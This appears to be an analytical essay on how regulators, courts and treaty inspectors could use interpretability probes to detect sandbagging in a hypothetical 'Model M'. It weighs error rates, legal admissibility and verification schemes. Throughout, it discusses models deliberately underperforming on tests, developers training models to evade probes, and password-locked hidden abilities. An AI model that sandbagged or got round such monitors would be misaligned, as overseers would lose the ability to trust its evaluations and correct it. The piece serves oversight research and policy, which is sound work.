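The rise from 27 to 87 per cent depends on the second tool being no more likely to flag an honest model when the first has already flagged it. Two tools that read the same activations will seldom meet this condition. If both learnt from examples in which someone told M to fail, both may flag a harmless habit of style that goes with those examples. A sparse autoencoder or a verbaliser works differently from a probe, but an unusual activation can mislead all three. All three can also miss the same cases. For example, M may have learnt to imitate a weaker model and have no internal sign of deliberate failure for them to detect.

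Suppose the second tool has the same overall error rates as the first, but also flags half of the honest models and 95 per cent of the sandbagging models that the first flagged. About 17 sandbagging models and 24 or 25 honest ones are then flagged by both tools. A model flagged by both has a 41 per cent chance of sandbagging, less than half the chance a regulator would calculate by assuming the tools were independent.

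An auditor can check whether the two tools make the same mistakes by running both on harmless copies of M. If each tool has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and their errors are independent, both would flag about one copy in 400. If they both flag the same three copies out of 100, they are making the same mistakes.

Evidence from methods other than the probe is more likely to be independent. The auditor could fine-tune M on a correct answer and see whether its score jumps, or search the training data for examples of deliberate failure. These methods give false alarms too, since fine-tuning also improved one of the harmless models in the UK AI Security Institute's game, but they are less likely to be wrong about the same models as the probe. Having a second team rerun the probe can expose a coding error or a lucky sample, but it won't remove a flaw in the probe itself.

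### Matching the evidence to the cost of a mistake

Let p be the chance that M sandbags, L the damage from releasing it if it does, and C the cost of some precaution. If the precaution would prevent all of the damage, it is worth taking when

p > C / L.

Suppose L is $100 million. Another probe-only audit costs about $137,000, so it is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.14 per cent, and the initial 2 per cent is already enough. Conditions on the release, such as extra monitoring and a restricted list of customers, might cost the developer $5 million. They are worthwhile if p is above 5 per cent, which it is after one positive result. Delaying the release for six months might cost $60 million, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 60 per cent, which requires two independent positive results.

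If L is $10 billion instead, the threshold for a delay falls to 0.6 per cent. A clean result from a sound probe lowers p to 0.2 per cent, so the release could go ahead. If the developer has trained against the probe, p is still 1.7 per cent after a clean result, which is high enough to justify a delay. With a potential loss this large, the burden is on the developer to show that M very probably doesn't sandbag.

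The formula treats harm to an innocent company like any other harm. That seems acceptable for a temporary precaution, but a fine is a punishment, and most people would want strong evidence of guilt before imposing one, even if the formula would allow it on weaker evidence. The table below takes this into account, and its figures for the last two decisions are judgments of fairness.

| Decision | Chance of a real problem | Replication | What the other side can challenge |
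|---|---|---|---|
| Order more tests | Below 1% can be enough | None beforehand | The scope and cost of the tests |
| Attach conditions to a release | A few per cent, or less if the possible harm is severe | The same team repeats the test on fresh questions | Factual errors, before the conditions take effect |
| Block a release for a limited time | Below 1% to above 50%, depending on the harm | A second team reruns the test during the block | The method and error rates, in a fast appeal |
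| Fine the developer | About 95%, plus evidence of fault | A second team uses a different kind of evidence | Everything, including the probe and its code |
| Accuse a state of breaking a treaty | Higher still, and never from internals alone | Laboratories in several countries agree | Everything, first in private |

A fine needs separate evidence of fault because M could sandbag without its developer knowing. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider for intentional or negligent infringements, and M's activations reveal little about the provider's intent or negligence. The provider's emails and test records would be more useful.

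One probe could hardly provide the required 95 per cent confidence. With a starting chance of 2 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent, its false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.1 per cent. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, an auditor would have to test about 3,000 harmless models without a false alarm, and the second sandbagging game had only three.

Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors in an audit without unduly influencing its conclusions. But a developer has to see the probe to contest the method, and could then train its next model to evade it. The authority could record a hash of M's weights, run the test, and disclose the probe only if it intends to impose a serious penalty. It should then stop using that probe. Serious decisions would therefore gradually use up the authority's best tests, which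 is another reason to reserve full disclosure for those decisions.

### Whether weak evidence should count

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, though he used to think interpretability was a realistic path to them. He still recommends using both, because interpretability can add a "de-correlated signal", one that tends to fail in different cases from the others. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes and again recommended combining methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe.

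An authority has good reason to open an inquiry on weak evidence. If it waited for near-certainty before ordering a second test, it would never collect the evidence that might make it certain.

But following up all 67 flagged models in the example with a $137,000 audit would cost $9.2 million, or about $510,000 for each sandbagging model among them. And if a weak positive result could lead directly to a fine, developers would have a reason not to run probes.

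Polygraphs illustrate the risk of screening with a moderately accurate test. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined 52 sets of laboratory results and concluded that polygraph readings correlate with deception in controlled situations. It plotted the results beside curves with accuracy scores of 0.81 and 0.91, on a scale where guesswork scores 0.5. Many probes score about as well. But the people tested were not trained to beat a polygraph, and lying in the laboratory almost never had consequences as serious as lying in real life. Examiners claimed that polygraphs would work better on people with more to lose, but the National Research Council found no compelling theory or clear evidence for this. Similarly, testing probes on planted flaws may not show how well they detect real ones.

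An examiner investigating a theft can ask about that theft, but someone screening employees has to ask general questions, such as whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. The National Research Council points out that an employee may not know whether a truthful answer is yes or no. Screening also produces many false positives for each true positive. If 10 of an agency's 10,000 employees were spies, a test with the error rates of M's probe would flag 9 spies and about 500 loyal employees. The agency would have to investigate them all or damage the careers of loyal staff. An AI regulator would do better to test a narrow claim about M than to screen every model for "deception".

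False assurance may be the greater danger. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. It is hard to say how complete an understanding is, as a discussion under Nanda's post shows. One commenter suggested that someone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and leave out any deception in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for far less, even of the tiny parts of models they try to explain. A further objection was that an apparently good reconstruction can include details nobody has understood.

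Weak evidence should therefore be enough to start an investigation but not to end one. Even a faint sign of sandbagging is a good reason to test M again, but if a probe finds no sandbagging, that is a poor reason to skip the behavioural tests or reduce monitoring after release, unless the auditor has shown that the probe still detects sandbagging in copies of M.

Another commenter on Nanda's post doubted that anyone could persuade outsiders that a model is deceptive without behavioural evidence. This hardly matters for a second round of tests, because the regulator only has to persuade itself. It matters more for a fine, which the regulator may have to defend in court.

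### What an American court would ask

In American federal courts, a party that offers expert testimony has to show that it is more likely than not to meet the requirements of the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023). The testimony has to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. In *Daubert*, a 1993 decision about scientific testimony, the Supreme Court listed five factors that judges can consider. M's probe would have a mixed record:

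| *Daubert* factor | The probe for Model M |
|---|---|
| Can anyone test the technique? | Yes, on copies of M with planted sandbagging |
| Has it been through peer review and publication? | Some probe research has, but this probe has not |
| What is its known or potential error rate? | Measurable for planted cases, unknown for natural ones |
| Do standards and controls exist? | Controls yes, official standards no |
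| Do scientists generally accept it? | For reading some properties, but not for proving sandbagging |

No single factor is decisive. According to the official notes in the U.S. Code, rejecting expert testimony is the exception rather than the rule, and the party offering it has to show that an opinion is reliable, a lower standard than showing that it is correct. A judge might well admit the probe result and leave the developer's lawyers to challenge it in front of the jury, but the result could still be too weak to win the case.

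The rule is stricter about exaggeration. Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts how Eric Lander, who was leading a presidential advisers' review of forensic testimony, asked the rule-makers for standards to ensure that it was valid and not overstated. Since 2023 the rule has stressed that an expert's opinion may not go beyond what the method supports. The notes also advise judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible. An auditor could testify that suppressing a direction raised M's score by 12 points and had no effect in harmless copies. But testimony that M intended to deceive its developer would invite the objection, drawn from a 1997 Supreme Court case, that there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. The auditor would also have to rule out obvious alternatives, such as M having misunderstood the format.

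Some state courts still use the older *Frye* test, which requires a method to be generally accepted in its field. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) notes the lack of professional agreement in forensic AI and warns that a popular model is not necessarily scientifically accepted. Popular interpretability tools may likewise lack that acceptance.

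An audit may also contain evidence written by AI, such as a verbaliser's description of an activation. Rule 702 already applies if an expert relies on that description, but the law is less clear if a lawyer presents it without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The federal committee's revised draft of a new Rule 707 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would give the other side notice, but the committee did not recommend adopting it. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panels discussing the proposal in October struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from the ordinary use of software. By November, officials were moving towards shelving the AI rules, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking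 Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

A model's own confession is almost as hard to use. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) proposes counting a model's report as evidence of its internal state only if researchers have identified that state without relying on the report, and then changed the state while keeping the prompt fixed. If M wrote that it was failing on purpose, an auditor could suppress the direction and see whether the confession and the wrong answers both disappeared.

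### What DNA software teaches about challenge

DNA matching has a much stronger scientific basis than polygraphs, and analysts can combine many genetic markers because people inherit most of them nearly independently. But interpreting mixed or faint samples requires software that defendants have often been unable to inspect. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) found 24 proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

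In *Chubbs*, a 2015 California case, the court reasoned that published descriptions of the method and existing validation studies were enough. A New Jersey court disagreed in *Pickett* in 2021. It noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and had a financial interest in the program. The defence could also cite FST, a program based on the same method. Auditors who had read FST's code found that it left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA. This omission was not documented, and it turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had the code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release.

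Cen and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need evidence of a flaw to get access, but need access to find the flaw. With interpretability, both regulators and developers could face this problem. A regulator needs access to the developer's model to find sandbagging, and an accused developer needs access to the regulator's probe to find out whether it works. A published paper about probes in general would not reveal a badly chosen layer or a mislabelled training set in the regulator's probe.

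### How European procedures differ

Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale in the EU, its maker must establish that it meets the AI Act's requirements. This is called a conformity assessment, and in most cases the maker can carry it out itself. General-purpose models such as M do not go through it.

The Act does not specify how much analysts may disagree about evidence in the documentation. Mahale tried tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and the circuit evidence failed at all three, even when the claim was the simplest explanation for an affected person, which had only two possible versions. The more common version appeared in 73 per cent of the analyses, and the 20 per cent tolerance requires 80 per cent.

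Before fining M's developer, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In *Tetra Laval*, a merger case from 2005, the court held that EU judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support its conclusions. The judges have no equivalent of the *Daubert* list, and nobody knows how they would apply the *Tetra Laval* standard to a probe. A circuit analysis that gave a different answer under another reasonable setting would be hard to defend as consistent.

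### Accusing a state

If treaty inspectors ran M's probe on 40 honest models a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. A treaty that treated every positive result as a breach would therefore probably lead to a false accusation in its first year.

Arms-control agreements have usually dealt with doubtful findings in a series of steps, without setting how probable a violation must be. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that samples from North Korea did not match the country's account of its plutonium. The agency asked for explanations, then for access to two more sites. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The laboratory results had justified the request for access, and the refusal strengthened the case against North Korea.

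The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar sequence. A state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for clarification, which is due within ten days. It can also request a challenge inspection at short notice, and the convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. But no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them, or that rivals would retaliate with their own requests.

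An accusation based on weak science can last for decades. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons for use in South-East Asia, partly because a laboratory had reported fungal toxins in a few samples of "yellow rain". Other laboratories mostly failed to confirm the result, and independent scientists concluded that the yellow material was largely bee droppings. The United States never formally withdrew the charge.

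If a state's inspectors find signs of sandbagging in a rival's model, the state should first ask the rival about them confidentially and offer to repeat the test jointly. The rival might have an innocent explanation, or might discover a fault in its own model. If it refuses both to explain the signs and to repeat the test, other governments can consider that refusal without understanding how a probe works.

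## Checking another state's models under a treaty

Before a state can question a rival about a suspicious probe result, its inspectors need access to the rival's model. A domestic regulator can fine a company that refuses access. A state that refuses faces only the response other governments choose, such as imposing sanctions or leaving the treaty, and they may do nothing.

Each side also has reason to suspect the other's equipment. The host will wonder whether a computer brought by the inspectors copies the weights, and the inspectors will wonder whether one provided by the host alters the results. Opening the computer doesn't resolve these doubts because, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

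The host also decides which models to declare. Even a flawless inspection of a declared model gives inspectors no information about a model the host has kept secret.

### What inspectors would count

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into four tasks. It covers only large-scale AI, defined as work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

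| What inspectors have to establish | How they might do it | What interpretability could add |
|---|---|---|
| The state trained and ran its declared models as it claims | Rerun random parts of the work and compare results | Nothing |
| The declared models follow the rules | Run agreed tests on the models, data and code | Evidence about hidden abilities and dispositions |
| Known data centres do no undeclared work | Compare the computing time used with the declared work | Nothing |
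| There are no hidden data centres | Track chips from the factory onwards | Nothing |

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which should eventually cover all four tasks. Security features inside the chips could record what each chip did. Separate devices could tap the traffic between chips, and others could measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

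The layers that rely on people could start soonest. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, any of whom might notice a violation. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and AI may reduce the number of people the project needs. The technical layers still require research, and mistakes in them could be expensive. If 4 million H100s had flawed security features, replacing them would cost about $120 billion.

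Interpretability could contribute only to the second task. Baker and colleagues include activations among the data a treaty could cover, but leave the choice of tests to whoever writes the rules. A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught. Suppose inspectors would detect 90 per cent of violations in the first three tasks, but only 30 per cent in the fourth, finding hidden data centres. The state would build a hidden data centre, even if a probe raised the chance of catching a declared model that breaks the rules to 99 per cent.

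An independent check on hidden data centres would help more. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a state with a 20 per cent chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another has only a 1 per cent chance of getting past both. As with two probes, this assumes that the mechanisms fail independently.

In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, inspectors would first visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They would then check that nobody was using those chips for a training run above an agreed size. One way is to let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with anything outside it, which leaves enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little to join a large training run. Neither step requires looking inside a model. Internals matter only for their third goal, genuine model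 evaluations, because they think an effective evaluation may require access to them.

Harack and colleagues go furthest in letting a rival test the model itself. While a data centre worked, its chips or network equipment would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that don't reveal the data but would later show if it had been changed. The state would then bring the data, including weights and code, to a neutral data centre that both sides had jointly built and guarded. If the data matched the commitments, a program there, which could include a probe, could test the real model and release only the result. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. They acknowledge that it isn't yet clear whether anyone can build a neutral data centre that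 is secure enough.

### Models that nobody declares

Baker and colleagues note that a state could hide a data centre underground or under water, or divide the work among many small sites. They therefore have more confidence in tracking the chips, which come from a narrow supply chain, as do Scher and Thiergart.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares such tracking with the itemised lists of nuclear material that states give to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks them against what its inspectors find. An AI version would list all the chips, memory and network hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

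Even a complete list of chips would leave some room to cheat, because inspectors can only estimate how much work the chips do. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month they provide

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

If the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent, the state could hide 360,000 chip-hours a month. At that rate, a secret training run of 5 million chip-hours would take about 14 months. But a state with 100 such data centres could hide 36 million chip-hours a month and finish the run in about four days, if it could train efficiently across all of them. These numbers are invented, but Harack and colleagues take the problem seriously enough that they deliberately assume training across many sites will work well.

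Some undeclared models need very little computing power. A state could let inspectors examine Model M and then fine-tune a secret copy for a purpose the treaty forbids. Baker and colleagues mostly leave small-scale uses like this out of their proposals. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a closely monitored data centre, so that inspectors know about every copy, but the monitoring would have to stop even the developer's own staff from taking the weights out.

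Intelligence agencies might notice if a state's economy or armed forces benefited from a model better than any it had declared. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that two important uses of advanced AI, cyber operations and developing more AI, may be hard to detect.

### Whether a treaty needs to look inside models

States could avoid the need for interpretability by limiting computing power instead of models' behaviour. Inspectors can establish that a model's training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations without knowing what the model has learnt. They may need to rerun parts of the training, but only to check whether the resulting weights match the originals.

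However, computing power is a poor proxy for what states worry about. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after two years a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would achieve what had once taken 10²⁶. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that reasoning models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without any new training. Daley therefore treats a computing threshold as a warning rather than a measure of capability. Two rivals might still want such a threshold, because each would learn that the other was training a large model while there was time to respond.

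Inspectors could also check some rules on behaviour without interpretability. They could search the training data for weapons research, read a filter's code, or ask the model to do what the treaty forbids. If the model complied, that would be enough to prove it could do so.

A model that passes is harder to judge. Harack and colleagues describe training code that locks a model's abilities behind a password, which the owner could use after the tests. They think inspectors would need to examine the code, which would help if the lock is visible there. But the code might look ordinary if the model learned the password from a few thousand examples in the training data. Inspectors could miss those examples among billions, and a test like the one for Model M would give them a second chance to find the lock.

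Rules about how a model tends to behave depend even more on interpretability. Scher and Thiergart discuss designing models to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. They say states should not rely on current evaluations to verify this, because the evaluations can't assess what a model tends to do and the developer might corrupt them.

States can verify limits on computing power without interpretability, but they would probably need it to verify a promise about how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. If a treaty included such a promise today, neither side could check it. A first treaty would do better to limit computing power, require tests of declared models, and treat findings from those models' internals as a reason for further tests.

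### What inspection gives away

Inspection can make a state less safe even if it has nothing to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the transparency needed to show compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. In simplified form, let V be the least access that would let inspectors detect a serious violation, and S the most access that the inspected state can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

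V ≤ S.

If V is greater than S, both sides may want a treaty but be unable to have one. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the security apparatus protecting his regime. They also observe that inspections reveal nothing new to a rival whose spies already know everything the inspectors would see.

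Daley applies the problem to AI, where the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and a military programme. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites are used for secret work.

Access to a model's internals could reveal still more. A test that shows M is not hiding its abilities also helps show how capable M is. An enemy might use a direction that controls M's refusals to disable the safeguards on a military version of M, or to make that version refuse legitimate orders.

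Daley worries most that attempts to solve the problem can make it worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves them less certain whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the treaty then use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better AI analysis would help inspectors find violations, but would also help them extract secrets from the same data.

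Harack is more optimistic, because both sides can read a program in advance and make sure it keeps only the answer, which they can't do with a human inspector. This should make a single test much safer. But Daley points out that a sequence of harmless-looking answers may reveal a laboratory's schedule, and that future AI systems may get more out of stored data than present ones. He wants states to measure such leaks beforehand, and to let the inspected side check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

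Harack and colleagues also suggest locating AI data centres away from military sites, a cheap measure that would let inspectors visit without seeing anything else of value.

Even with better instruments, governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, during negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but according to Daley both numbers were political judgments. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

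### Missile factories and warheads

Some nuclear inspections have revealed little more than a treaty required. In 1987 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Inspectors from the other side did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans could X-ray any container large enough to hold a banned missile, without needing to see how the factory made missiles that were still legal.

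Inspectors could also watch what leaves a data centre, but a model is much easier to smuggle out than a missile. A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the model also leaves the original in place, so nobody would notice anything missing.

Confirming that a container holds a nuclear warhead is more like testing a model. An inspector can measure the radiation, but a detailed reading would reveal part of the design. Since the 1990s, scientists from countries including the United States, Russia, Britain and Norway have worked on devices called information barriers, which measure the radiation but hide the reading and show only a green or red light. Green might mean that the container holds more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. Both sides examine the device beforehand. No treaty has yet relied on such a device to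 confirm warheads.

The program that tests M in an enclave does a similar job, since it reveals only a few numbers or a pass/fail result. But M's developer can train M to change what a probe reads, whereas physics determines what radiation plutonium emits. The two states may also disagree about what counts as deception, while scientists on both sides agree on what plutonium is.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe further differences between chemical and AI inspections. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The procedures that chemical inspectors adopted in 1997 still largely work, but those for AI might need constant revision because the technology changes every 6 to 24 months. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

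They also examined 33 arms control treaties to see who did the inspecting. Under bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution about 47 per cent of the time. A treaty between only the United States and China would therefore probably start with mutual inspection. For a treaty with many members, they recommend a new organisation, with inspections that start automatically when monitors detect unusual computing activity, so that no government would have to accuse a state with powerful allies.

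A treaty can also make its own verification easier. Harack and colleagues mention the START nuclear treaty, which required both sides to broadcast data from missile tests without encryption. An AI treaty could limit the number and complexity of declarations, so that a state could not overwhelm inspectors with paperwork.

### A joint inspection of Model M

Suppose state B has declared Model M, and a treaty lets state A check whether M deliberately underperforms on tests of biological capability. No treaty provides for this today, but the proposals suggest how it might work.

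The two states would first choose the program together and agree on how it finds the direction associated with deliberate failure, how many times it may run, and what result counts as a violation. Both would need to read the program, because A could hide a function in it that steals secrets, and B could weaken it. A would keep its questions secret so that B couldn't train M on them, but B would want to know that the questions were about biology and not an attempt to find out what M knew about B's submarines. Harack and colleagues suggest checking secret tests against open ones that both sides trust.

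Each state could then prepare altered copies of M inside the neutral data centre. A would plant sandbagging in some copies, and B would make harmless changes to others, so each could measure the kind of error it feared most.

To establish M's identity, B would commit to M's weights before the test. Equipment in B's data centres would also record commitments to the inputs M received and the answers it gave to users. A would pick 300 of these answers at random, and the neutral data centre would run M again on the same inputs. If all 300 matched, A could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the recorded answers came from another model. The comparison has to allow for small numerical differences between chips, and it can't cover answers that the equipment never recorded.

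The states could run the test by adapting a design by Baker and colleagues, in which A supplies and guards the computers and B controls what leaves the building. B could then repeat the test on its own chips. If one set of chips had a hidden function, the two results would probably differ. To make this comparison, B would have to convert M's software to run on A's hardware.

The program should report that M met the threshold for sandbagging, that it didn't, or that the test failed. Without the third option, a test could be mistaken for a pass when the tool had stopped working on the copies with planted sandbagging. Both states should receive the result at the same time, so that neither can suppress it.

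If M met the threshold, B could dispute the result. The program would repeat the test on fresh questions, and the states might then try fine-tuning, which depends less on the original direction. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to a temporary shutdown of the data centre or a partial penalty.

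A serious dispute might require people to explore M's internals, and they would inevitably learn some of B's secrets. Baker and colleagues cite a proposal to physically isolate volunteer inspectors so that they can't pass on what they see, but few interpretability researchers would probably volunteer for long.

### Where talks and trials stand

The United States and China have not agreed to let each other check their AI models. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The governments planned another exchange by November. An incident channel could help one side ask the other privately about a suspicious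 result, but would not by itself let either inspect the other's models.

Trials of the technology have so far involved cooperative partners. The closest to a cross-border inspection was the Google DeepMind pilot, in which Singapore's AI safety institute put secret questions to a proprietary American model. But the pilot did not examine the model's internals or test the technology against a government that was trying to cheat.

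Research on that harder problem has received little money. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for devices that could monitor or restrict AI chips. They expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work after an announcement in 2025.

Daley wants joint technical tests to begin before governments settle into fixed negotiating positions. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too quickly for that timetable, so he proposes short, repeated exercises that could start unofficially. An open-weight model would suit the first exercise on a model's internals, because neither side would have to reveal secret weights. American and Chinese researchers could each plant flaws in copies of the model and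 see whether the other side's tools found them.
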